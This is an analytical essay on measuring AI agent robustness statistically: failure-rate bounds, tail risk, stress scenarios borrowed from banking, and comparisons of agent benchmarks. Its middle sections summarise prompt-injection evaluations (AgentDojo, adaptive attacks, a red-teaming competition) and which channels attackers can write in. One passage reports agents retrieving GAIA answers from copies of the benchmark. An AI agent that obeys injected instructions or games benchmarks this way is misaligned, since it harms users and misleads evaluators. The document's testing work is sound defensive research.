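| Share that fail over 10% of the time | $P_{p \sim D}[f(p) > 0.1]$ | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Worst one in 100 | $Q(100)$ | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Worst case | $\max_{p \in S} f(p)$ | 100% | 20% | 100% |

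(The fixed variation now fails 1% of the time.) A team trying to improve the worst case would repair only that one variation, which contributes little to the mean. A team trying to improve the mean could work on either the 950 or the 49, since each group accounts for almost half of it. The tail measures improve noticeably only if the team works on the 49. Researchers often call it probabilistic robustness when the share in the second row is required to stay below some limit.

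Both the mean and the tail measures depend on how often events occur. These frequencies are hardest to estimate for the tail, because logs contain few examples of rare events.

### What 300 clean runs can show

In practice, the tester doesn't know $f$ and has to sample. Suppose the agent handles 300 independently drawn perturbations without a failure. If its true failure rate were $r$, a record that clean would have probability $(1-r)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $r$ is 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general rule: after $n$ clean runs, the upper limit is about

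$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence this is $3/n$, so showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about 3 billion clean ones.

The limit holds only for the distribution from which the 300 perturbations were drawn. If they were all rewordings by one language model, the result doesn't cover lost replies or angry customers. The draws also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but they reveal much less about untested tasks than runs on 300 independently drawn tasks would.

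Some formulas need many more runs than others to support the same limit on the failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation and calculates them with Hoeffding's inequality, which it acknowledges is very conservative. With that formula, 300 clean runs support a limit no lower than 7.1%, and a 1% limit takes about 15,000. For pass-or-fail results, a tester can instead use the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce so few failures. It gives the 1% limit above for 300 clean runs, and about 1.6% if one of the 300 fails.

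Small differences between agents also take many runs to establish. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) compared possible actions after a failure and measured how often a statistical test could certify the best one. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, the test certified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs of each action. When it led by 6 points, which is about the size of many gaps in agent tests, the test almost never certified it, even with 512 runs of each.

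A tester can save runs by proving that failure is impossible in some cases. If the proof covers all but a share $w$ of cases, and the agent fails on a share $p_R$ of the remaining cases, the total failure rate is $w\,p_R$. Suppose the airline's payment software blocks every refund on a basic fare, and only 5% of conversations involve a fare on which a wrong refund is still possible. Then 300 clean runs drawn from that 5% are enough to show that the overall rate of wrong refunds is below 0.05%. Sampling from all conversations would take 6,000 clean runs to show this.

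All of this arithmetic assumes that nobody is looking for the failures. If one request in 1,000 produces an undeserved refund, a test with 300 draws misses the problem 74% of the time. Someone who can make 1,000 independent tries finds it 63% of the time:

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

That person can then send the same request again, so for them the failure rate is no longer one in 1,000.

### When an opponent belongs in the test

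*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses the measured failure rates of an agent's tools to bound the chance that the agent breaks a rule. It describes three settings in which a measured rate is sound: the failures come from outside events, the inputs come only from sources an attacker can't influence, or the tool withstands the changes an attacker could make. A stress test can follow the same rule. Passengers can't make the refund tool lose its reply, so the airline can use the failure rate in its logs. It can't rely on logged rates in the same way for passengers' messages, because passengers choose what they write and some gain from a mistake.

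Realistic conditions include an opponent whenever someone who would profit from a failure can write in one of the agent's channels. The danger grows if that person can see the result and try again. The opponent may look like an ordinary customer. For example, a passenger who was refused a refund can ask again the next day in different words. Gilmer and colleagues described a similar attacker, who submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Rewordings therefore need a worst-case test as well as an average-case one, at least where money is at stake.

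For the airline agent, the possible authors differ by channel, and even within one.

| Channel | Who can write there | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Any customer | Hardly anything, though policy limits what a customer can authorise |
| Instructions and policies | Airline staff | An outsider would have to break in |
| Carried-over context | The customer, in earlier chats | What the software chooses to save |
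| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | The airline's review of new tools |
| Tool results: fare and booking status | The booking system | An outsider would have to break in |
| Tool results: remarks, emails, web pages | Passengers, or anyone at all | The place and length of the text, but hardly its content |

The attacker in the last row is very unlike one restricted to a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues call the input that an attacker alters the "starting point" and ask where it comes from. An attacker who writes an email has no starting point, because the whole email is the attacker's own work. In their terms, this is close to an unconstrained input if only the agent reads the email, and to a non-suspicious input if an employee reads it too. A limit on the number of changed words would fit neither case. The natural perturbation set is any text that fits in the fields outsiders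 can fill, with everything else unchanged.

Limiting a test to text that an attacker could control can exclude most of a web page. In WASP, which tests browsing agents on simulated Reddit and GitLab sites, pages consist mostly of fixed parts such as the button for posting a comment. *Heads of Security* (2026) treats those parts as trusted, and treats posts, issue titles, issue descriptions and links as text that an attacker could have written. A tester who put a hostile instruction on the button would assume an attacker who controls the whole website.

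It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can train on samples from it. A published collection of hostile texts is also fixed, so developers can adjust their agents to it, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the agent.

### AgentDojo and what followed

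The historical reference for such tests is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals across these four settings. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The hostile text appears only where a third party could realistically have put it and where the agent will read it during the task, such as in an incoming email.

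*AgentDojo* reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. In 2024, models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack. Attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for them. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones often failed at the attacker's task too. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent is incompetent. It can also come from a defence that refuses many harmless actions, which is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says any security claim should report both task completion and attack success.

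The 629 cases are every combination of the tasks and goals that the team thought of, weighted equally. They are not a sample of what attackers do, so none of these percentages is the probability that a user will suffer an attack.

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed test suites. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an exercise that CAISI, a US government centre for testing AI, ran with its British counterpart. The strongest standard attack on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time in *AgentDojo*'s office setting. Attacks developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the attackers had not practised on.

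CAISI also repeated attacks on five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. The average doesn't show which ones, and this matters a great deal because the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files.

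By 2026, developers were publishing results by number of attempts and by type of software. VentureBeat reported these figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a document that Anthropic released in February:

| Setting | One attempt | By the 200th attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | Not reported | 57.1% |

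An agent can look invulnerable or badly exposed depending on which attack surface the tester uses. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models on *AgentDojo* with two attack surfaces to see whether comparisons between models stay the same across both.

A public competition showed most clearly how the average case differs from the worst case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Yet participants successfully attacked all 13 models at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Even at a 0.5% success rate, someone making 139 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust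 models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test suite collected from weak models will therefore make strong models look more robust than they are.

The newest models do better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent draws, the absence of successful attacks would still allow a success rate of up to 2.3%. Even that limit doesn't apply to the model in use, because the scenarios weren't drawn from the attacks people will try next year.

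Test designers have also made the agent's decision harder. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds in a tool result would be safe in many older tests but useless to a customer who asks it to follow the steps in a hotel's confirmation email.

### A search that starts from the logs

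*AgentNoiseBench* takes a middle course between typical trouble and an opponent, with kinds of noise from real logs and examples chosen for the harm they do. Five kinds affect users' messages, including ambiguous and contradictory instructions, and five affect tool results, including failures, missing data and false information. A language model $\mathcal{G}$ rewrites each message or tool result $x$, following instructions $\theta$. The search adjusts those instructions to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent:

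$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) = 1$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the reference agent's loss of performance, and the condition on the right requires the task to stay solvable. Wang and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 as their example of a reference agent. They then froze the instructions and used them to test 24 models. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. These are some of the success rates on τ²-bench:

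| Model | Clean | Noisy user | Noisy tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 87% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 81% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 73% | 65% | 57% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 50% | 30% |

Qwen3-Max had the best clean score but fell behind three of these models when the tools were noisy. A test with mild random noise might not have revealed this change in ranking.

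However, the search weakens the claim that the test is realistic, because it ignores how common each example is within its category. Suppose 10% of customers write ambiguous requests, and the search settles on a kind of ambiguity found in one in 1,000 of those requests. The test then measures something that happens in one conversation in 10,000, under a label that applies to one in ten. The objective allows this because it only requires requests to be solvable, and a bizarre request can be solvable, so the examples resemble the logs less as the tester searches more thoroughly.

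The scores also suggest that the search fell far short of finding the worst case. It was supposed to find what hurts the reference agent most, but on τ²-bench o3 lost a smaller share of its score to noisy tools than any other model did. If o3 was the reference throughout, either it is unusually robust or the search found general difficulties and missed o3's own weak points. The frozen instructions do make comparisons between models fairer, because they are the same for every model.

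Running the same categories twice, first with examples drawn at random from the logs and then with examples chosen by the search, would separate the two effects. The first score would estimate how much ordinary noise hurts performance, and the difference between the scores would show how much more the search hurts it.

### Severe but plausible scenarios

Banks have long faced the same choice. Their regulators ask them to test whether they could survive economic conditions that are both severe and plausible. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) calculates such conditions by setting a minimum plausibility and searching for the worst scenario that meets it.

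Their measure of plausibility is the Mahalanobis distance. A scenario $r$ is a list of values for economic factors such as interest rates, $\mu$ is the list of their expected values, and $\text{Cov}$ is a matrix that records how much each factor varies and which ones move together:

$$\text{Maha}(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{T}\,\text{Cov}^{-1}\,(r-\mu)}$$

With a single factor, this is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. With several, it also penalises unusual combinations. Suppose two interest rates have a correlation of 0.8. If both rise by two standard deviations, the distance is 2.1. If one rises by two and the other falls by two, it is 6.3, because rates that normally move together seldom part so sharply. The search then looks for the lowest expected profit, CEP, within a distance $k$:

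$$\min_{r:\ \text{Maha}(r)\,\le\,k} \text{CEP}(r)$$

Breuer and colleagues compared this with a scenario a person might pick, in which the economy shrinks by 3%. That scenario has a distance of 5.42, which makes it very extreme. The bank in their example had lent a million euros, either in euros or in Swiss francs, to borrowers with a low credit rating.

| Loans | Expected profit | Economy shrinks by 3% | Worst scenario at the same distance |
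|---|---|---|---|
| In euros | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| In Swiss francs | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |

The recession hardly affects the foreign-currency loans, so a bank that tested only this scenario would conclude that it was safe. But an equally plausible change, mostly in the exchange rate, would cost the bank more than the 80,000 euros of capital that regulators required it to hold. Stress testing an agent with timeouts alone could be the same mistake, because a problem that harms one agent may not harm another.

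In the worst scenario for the same franc loans at a distance of 4, separate changes in the exchange rate, interest rates and the economy explained only about 66% of the loss. The rest came from these changes happening together. A tester who injects one fault at a time will miss such combined effects.

Breuer and colleagues proved that a stress scenario is most plausible when the factors the tester doesn't deliberately change take the values one would expect given the stressed ones. In an agent test, a long outage of the booking tool should therefore come with what usually accompanies outages, such as impatient customers and a slow backup. Keeping everything else normal makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but it makes the scenario less realistic.

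### Can a language model supply the likelihood?

For agents, the corresponding score would be the worst success rate among perturbations that occur with at least some minimum probability $c$:

$$R_c = \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\min_{p:\ P_D(p)\,\ge\,c} s(p(t))\Big]$$

This works reasonably well for tool failures that an operator has counted. These numbers are invented:

| Fault | Share of conversations | Agent's success rate |
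|---|---|---|
| A lookup times out once | 1 in 50 | 95% |
| The booking tool is down throughout | 1 in 400 | 80% |
| The reply to a refund request is lost | 1 in 2,000 | 60% |

With a minimum frequency of one in 1,000 conversations, the score is 80%, and with a minimum of one in 10,000, it is 60%. But if the tester divides the outages into four equally common causes, each occurs in only one conversation in 1,600. All four then fall below the one-in-1,000 minimum, and the score for that test rises from 80% to 95%. Averaging over the hardest 1% of conversations avoids most of this problem, because relabelling the outages doesn't change how many conversations they affect. That average is 89.5% with or without the division, as long as the four causes are equally hard for the agent.

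Bank testers met a similar difficulty. Earlier methods considered only a set of scenarios with a fixed total probability, such as 95%. Breuer and colleagues cite an example in which two managers study the same bonds, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310, and the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) explains that the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution when the factors are normally distributed. The boundary that holds 95% of the probability therefore moves outward as factors are added, here from a distance of 13.4 to 18.8. Breuer and colleagues avoided this effect by fixing the distance instead of the probability.

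Text has no agreed list of factors, but a language model assigns a probability to any message. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020) rates financial scenarios by their log-likelihood under a distribution fitted to past data. Rating customers' messages in the same way would penalize length, because a message's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.2, a message of 20 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-14}$ and one of 40 tokens about $10^{-28}$. A fixed minimum probability would therefore mostly exclude long messages.

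Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length, but it also makes a single very unlikely token hard to detect in a long message, even if that token changes the destination. For example, if 99 tokens in a 100-token message each have a probability of 0.5 and the other has a probability of one in a million, the message's perplexity is 2.28, compared with 2 if all 100 had a probability of 0.5.

A sentence's probability also doesn't show how common its meaning is. Customers can ask for a cancellation in millions of ways, each extremely rare, even though the request is common. A second problem is that a general language model is trained on internet text, which differs from what this airline's passengers type on their phones. Training it further on the airline's own messages would help with the second problem, but not the first.

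It seems better to apply the likelihood limit to countable events, such as a missing booking number, a correction in mid-conversation or a lost reply, and then to take the wording from real messages. A language model's probabilities could still help to flag odd drafts for a person to review. But they are no basis for deciding which attacks to include, because a planted note in plain, polite English may be highly probable as text whether or not anyone is likely to plant it.

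A tester can also start with a disaster and look for the most likely conditions that would cause it, which is called reverse stress testing. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) recommends finding a set of scenarios, including some that are almost as likely as the first, because a single scenario could leave other weaknesses unnoticed. For the airline, the disaster might be a double refund, and the tester might find that a lost reply is enough to cause it when the customer writes again within a minute. An engineer can act on that finding without settling what counts as plausible.

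All these methods depend on a good model of rare events. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) warns that a model can match the usual range of every factor and the correlations between factors, yet still produce the wrong kind of extreme scenarios. Similarly, a tester who relies on an airline's logs from quiet months could misjudge what happens on a day when storms cancel half the flights.

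### Certificates for agents

Statistical certificates apply the sampling arithmetic to whole systems. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts precisely. The program draws independent prompts, checks each answer, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval. For example, a small model, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts, with 95% confidence.

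The main advantage of this approach is that anyone can read the distribution and object to it. But if the tester fixes an "adversarial" distribution in advance, the attacks can't adapt to the agent. A high failure rate is bad news whatever real attackers do, but a low one is reassuring only if their attacks resemble the simulated ones.

Certificates for agents must also account for sequences of steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests that start an agent at each of several milestones to see whether it could complete a dangerous task. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The arithmetic for that result also applies to a four-step fraud against the airline, if the tester counts the fraudster's successes.

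If each step has an 8.8% chance of success, the chance of 40 failures in a row is still $0.912^{40}$, or 2.5%. At that rate, the chance of passing all four steps in a row is $0.088^4$, or about 6 in 100,000. If any failure sends the fraudster back to the start, a run of four successes could end at any of 166 points in 169 single-step attempts. The total risk is therefore at most $166 \times 0.00006$, or about 1%.

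If the fraudster keeps the progress already made, each step needs to succeed only once. The same forty failures then keep the risk below 1% for only 10 attempts. If an airline lets its agent remember earlier chats, fraudsters might keep some of their progress between attempts, even though the model hasn't changed.

The certificate assumes that an attack's chance of success at each step is never higher in service than in the test, whatever has happened so far. The test doesn't check this assumption. It fails if an opponent learns from each refusal, or if a hidden common cause affects several steps. For example, if every step succeeds on days when a fraud check is offline and fails on all other days, completing four steps is no harder than completing one.

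### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A sample of a few hundred perturbations may contain no failures and still help predict what will happen in millions of conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it gets a harmful answer and corresponds to $f(p)$ above. A prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one in one run out of 10,000.

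They found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of prompts. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate $f$ for each prompt in the test, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log f)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of how rare it is.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in service, and convert the score back to a probability.

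Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. Extrapolating this trend gives failure rates of 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 12.9% for the worst in 100,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 prompts and ran each one once would probably have seen no failures.

The forecasts were rough but useful. In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the most extreme ones. The line depends on just ten points, so a different sample can change it considerably.

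The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that opponents don't adapt. It also needs good estimates of very small probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could get these directly from the model, as the probability that it would write a particular sentence. That isn't possible for a double refund, which depends on several tool calls and their results. The tester would have to run each perturbed task many times, and 1,000 runs of each of 900 tasks is 900,000 conversations. The airline could reduce that number by running each task a few times and using the remaining runs on those that came closest to failing, but the calculation would have to account for this selection.

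## What can an evaluation claim from the perturbations it used?

Published stress tests give conflicting results on whether broken tools or reworded requests do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues found that tool faults and altered interfaces hardly lowered most models' success, while rewording hurt some models much more than others. In *AgentRobustBench*, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that rewording lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points, while an error on the first tool call lowered it by about 30. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues also found noisy tools more harmful than noisy users. A developer deciding whether to improve an agent's error handling or its understanding of customers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which study they used.

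### What the Princeton study did

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 verified airline tasks of τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times unchanged, and then under three kinds of perturbation:

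- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of someone typing casually, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept up this style in later messages.
- **Tool faults.** Software around the tools injected a fault into each call with a probability of 0.2. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of the faults.
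- **Interface changes.** At "medium" intensity, the tools returned renamed fields, different date and time formats, and replies wrapped in an extra layer.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a robustness score for each kind of perturbation, which is the ratio of accuracy with the perturbation to accuracy without it, capped at 1. Averaged over the 15 agents, the scores are 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for interface changes and 0.86 for rewording. Twelve agents score at least 0.95 for tool faults, while the rewording scores range from 0.76 to 0.96.

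The study measures robustness, consistency between runs, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often the agent breaks rules, and how badly). Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on GAIA.

The pattern is less clear on GAIA in other ways too. In Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, 12 of 13 agents score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. In Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, four of 12 agents score below 0.90 for robustness to faults, and the average for robustness to rewording is 0.81, compared with 0.91 on the airline tasks.

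### Why the studies disagree

The three studies are easier to compare when each loss is expressed as a fraction of the clean score. Two of them tested GPT-5.2, and o4-mini is the best-known model in the third.

| Study | Model | Lost to changes on the user's side | Lost to tool trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 13% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 11% | 25% |
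| Zhou and colleagues | o4-mini | 7% | 39% |

(Zhou and colleagues' 7% also includes rewordings of tool descriptions. It corresponds to 4.9 points with a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, so the true loss could be zero.)

Zhou and colleagues tested mostly small open models, which might be worse at recovering from errors. But GPT-5.2 kept all of its success under faults in one study and lost a quarter of it when tools were noisy in another, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the Princeton entry is the version without extended reasoning, though Wang and colleagues found no close relation between reasoning ability and robustness. Small models don't always handle faults badly, either. In Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results, that small model from early 2024 scores 1.000 for faults, while its successor scores 0.806 in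 the *Claude 3.5 Haiku* results.

Both GPT-5.2 results come from conversations with several turns, on closely related customer service benchmarks, so the number of turns can't explain why they disagree. *AgentRobustBench* uses single requests, though, and longer conversations might give an agent more chances to recover.

Errors in τ-bench's answer key don't explain the high fault scores. The eight most robust agents all score at least 0.97 for faults on the verified tasks, and so do the eight most robust in Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes the tasks with known errors.

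In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues always injected errors at the first call. This timing should have made the benchmark gentler, because Wang and colleagues found that noise in the middle of a task usually did more harm than noise at the beginning or end.

The rates are a much better explanation, because they differ more than they appear to. In the Princeton pseudocode, the software that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail:

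$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

The agent therefore sees about 2% of calls fail, not 20%. The chance of at least one visible fault is 10% in a five-call task and 19% in a ten-call task, whereas every faulty run in *AgentRobustBench* has one.

This difference alone could account for most of the gap. Suppose an agent loses 39% of its successes whenever it encounters a fault, as o4-mini did. In the Princeton test, it would still score 0.96 on five-call tasks and 0.93 on ten-call tasks, which look close to perfect. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that "models handle genuine technical failures gracefully", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that most agents lose few tasks when about 2% of calls end in a visible failure. Under the pseudocode, a call that ends in a fault also never runs, so the test doesn't cover cases where a refund goes through but the reply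 is lost. The paper acknowledges that its perturbations cover only a subset of what agents encounter in practice.

The disagreement with Wang and colleagues is harder to resolve. Their search selected noise by how much damage it did, and some of that noise was false or misleading information, which the Princeton test doesn't inject. But false information can't fully explain the disagreement, because the most harmful kind of tool noise was failure to run a tool, which cut the average score to 0.31. Wang and colleagues describe these failures as unavailable tools and services, which a retry may not fix. They don't report how many calls failed or for how long, so readers can't separate the effect of frequent faults from that of severe ones.

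The similar losses on the user's side may also be a coincidence. None of Wang and colleagues' five kinds of user noise is an ordinary paraphrase. Contradictory instructions were the most harmful, while ambiguous ones did only limited damage.

### What the rewordings changed

The Princeton rewordings aren't all equivalent to the originals. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording mentions France and asks about Paris, which removes two steps. Other rewordings could omit information the agent needs. The team told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the filter the team describes only removes leftover formatting and very short outputs.

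Rabanser and colleagues think rewording does more harm on GAIA because the tasks are open-ended. An airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer words it, whereas a small misreading of a GAIA question can start a different web search. This is plausible, but grading may also contribute. GAIA accepts only answers that match the correct one almost exactly, so if a rewording loses an instruction about the format, a right answer could be marked wrong.

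Rewording may also have blocked a way to cheat. The team discovered that agents sometimes got GAIA's answers from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and searching for a question in its original words is more likely to turn up such a copy. The final version blocks the common sites and closes two other leaks, including file paths that contained the benchmark's name.

The categories also overlap on GAIA, where the interface condition edits the question as well as the tools' output. In one example, it changes "Paris" to "paris", rewrites the date, and adds "Please" and "Thank you". A drop in performance under the interface condition could therefore come from the edited question.

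### Points, shares and capped ratios

A loss can be larger in points but smaller as a share of the clean score, as the *AgentPerturb* results showed. Testers can also report the increase in failures. The agents below are invented:

| | Clean | Perturbed | Points lost | Share of successes lost | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 60% | 20 | 25% | 100% |
| Agent B | 40% | 28% | 12 | 30% | 20% |

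An airline needs the drop in percentage points if it wants to know how many more conversations in every 100 would go wrong. The share of successes lost is more useful for comparing how fragile two agents are when their clean scores are far apart. Staff who fix the agent's mistakes would care most about the last column, because agent A would double their work.

A weak agent can also get a high robustness score when that score is a ratio. Claude 3 Haiku completes only 20.5% of the verified airline tasks but scores 0.98 for overall robustness. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* results, the newer model completes 60.3% and scores 0.92. Ranking the two by robustness alone would put Claude 3 Haiku first.

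Capping the ratio at 1 biases the average downward, because it removes chance gains but keeps chance losses. Suppose a perturbation has no effect, and five tests produce ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 by chance. Their average is 1. Capping reduces the last two ratios to 1.0 and the average to 0.94, which looks like a 6% loss.

The bias grows as the test gets smaller. An agent that succeeds on 32% of 25 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points:

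$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{25}} \approx 0.093$$

If each attempt independently has a 32% chance of success, the capped ratio between two identical tests of this agent averages only about 0.87, so a published score of 0.87 from a test this small would not be evidence of fragility.

If a perturbation had no effect, roughly half the agents would still do slightly better than before by luck, and the cap would record each of them as exactly 1. In the Princeton table for the verified airline tasks, seven of the 13 agents score 1.00 for faults, nine for interface changes and one for rewording. The fault and interface results are therefore close to what harmless perturbations would produce, at least for most agents. If rewording had no effect, the chance of at most one of the 13 agents scoring 1.00 would be about 0.2%.

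The agents' lower scores are good evidence that the reworded tasks were harder, but not that the agents misunderstood casual language. The team generated the rewordings once and reused them, so a few rewordings that had lost information could have lowered every agent's score.

An evaluation is more useful if it publishes the clean score, the perturbed score and the uncapped difference between them, with its uncertainty. Readers can then calculate any ratio they want and see when an agent improves under the perturbation. An improvement is worth investigating because the edit may have given away part of the answer.

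### How much agents vary with no perturbation

A model's runs can differ even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, is set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to small rounding differences in the arithmetic and to the way servers group requests. In an agent, one different word can lead to a different tool call, which may change every later step.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, and a tester runs each of 25 tasks once without the perturbation and once with it. Even if the perturbation has no effect, the agent will succeed on about four tasks in the clean run and fail them in the perturbed run. Those tasks would look like convincing examples in a paper. About four others will show the opposite result, but a tester who reads only the failures after perturbation won't notice them.

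Selecting tasks by their clean results can make a harmless perturbation appear to lower an agent's score. Testers often keep only the tasks an agent solved, because a perturbation can't cause a failure on a task the agent already fails. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. If it attempts 100 tasks, it will solve about 80. Running those 80 again with a harmless perturbation will produce about 64 successes, so the score appears to fall from 100% to 80%. The tester can avoid this error by also rerunning the selected tasks without the perturbation and comparing the two sets of new runs.

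Repeated clean runs show how much variation is normal. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with outcome consistency, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task:

$$C = \text{average over tasks of } (2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Four readers pointed out that an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

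The consistency score can also be used to estimate how uncertain a robustness score is. GPT-5.2 has a consistency of 0.795 on the verified airline tasks. With five runs per task, this implies an average variance of

$$\frac{1 - 0.795}{4} \times \frac{5}{4} \approx 0.064$$

for a single run. (The factor of 5/4 corrects for the fact that five runs tend to understate the variance.) There are 130 runs in each condition, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, and the ratio of the two has one of about 0.05. GPT-5.2's rewording score of 0.872 therefore probably reflects a real loss on these tasks. Its perfect score for faults could still hide a true loss of 5% or more.

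This calculation treats the 26 tasks as fixed. Any estimate for other airline tasks has to include the added uncertainty from testing only these. Zhou and colleagues account for this by repeatedly resampling their tasks, which gives intervals of about 7 points either way. Wang and colleagues publish much narrower ranges, with standard deviations of 4 points or less, but these describe only the variation between runs. They used a quarter of each customer service benchmark, so the uncertainty about the remaining tasks is larger than those figures suggest. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend statistical models that estimate how difficult each item is and divide the variation in scores among its sources.

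A stress tester could extend such a model to separate the effects of tasks, runs and individual perturbations. If most of the loss comes from two rewordings out of 130, a person should read those two before concluding that the agent is sensitive to wording.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A test with modest evidence can still support a useful claim, as long as the claim is equally modest.

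| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent can fail under this change | One valid, solvable case |
| The agent loses this many points under this distribution | Random draws from the distribution, a stated source for its frequencies, and repeated clean runs |
| The agent withstands every change in this set | A proof, or a test of every change |
| The agent is robust in deployment | Evidence that the test predicts failures in service |

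One transcript in which the agent pays a refund twice justifies the first claim, and an engineer can start work on the problem. The transcript doesn't show that the lost reply *caused* the double payment, because the agent might sometimes pay twice anyway. If the agent pays twice in six of ten runs with the lost reply and in none of ten runs without it, the lost reply is very probably the cause.

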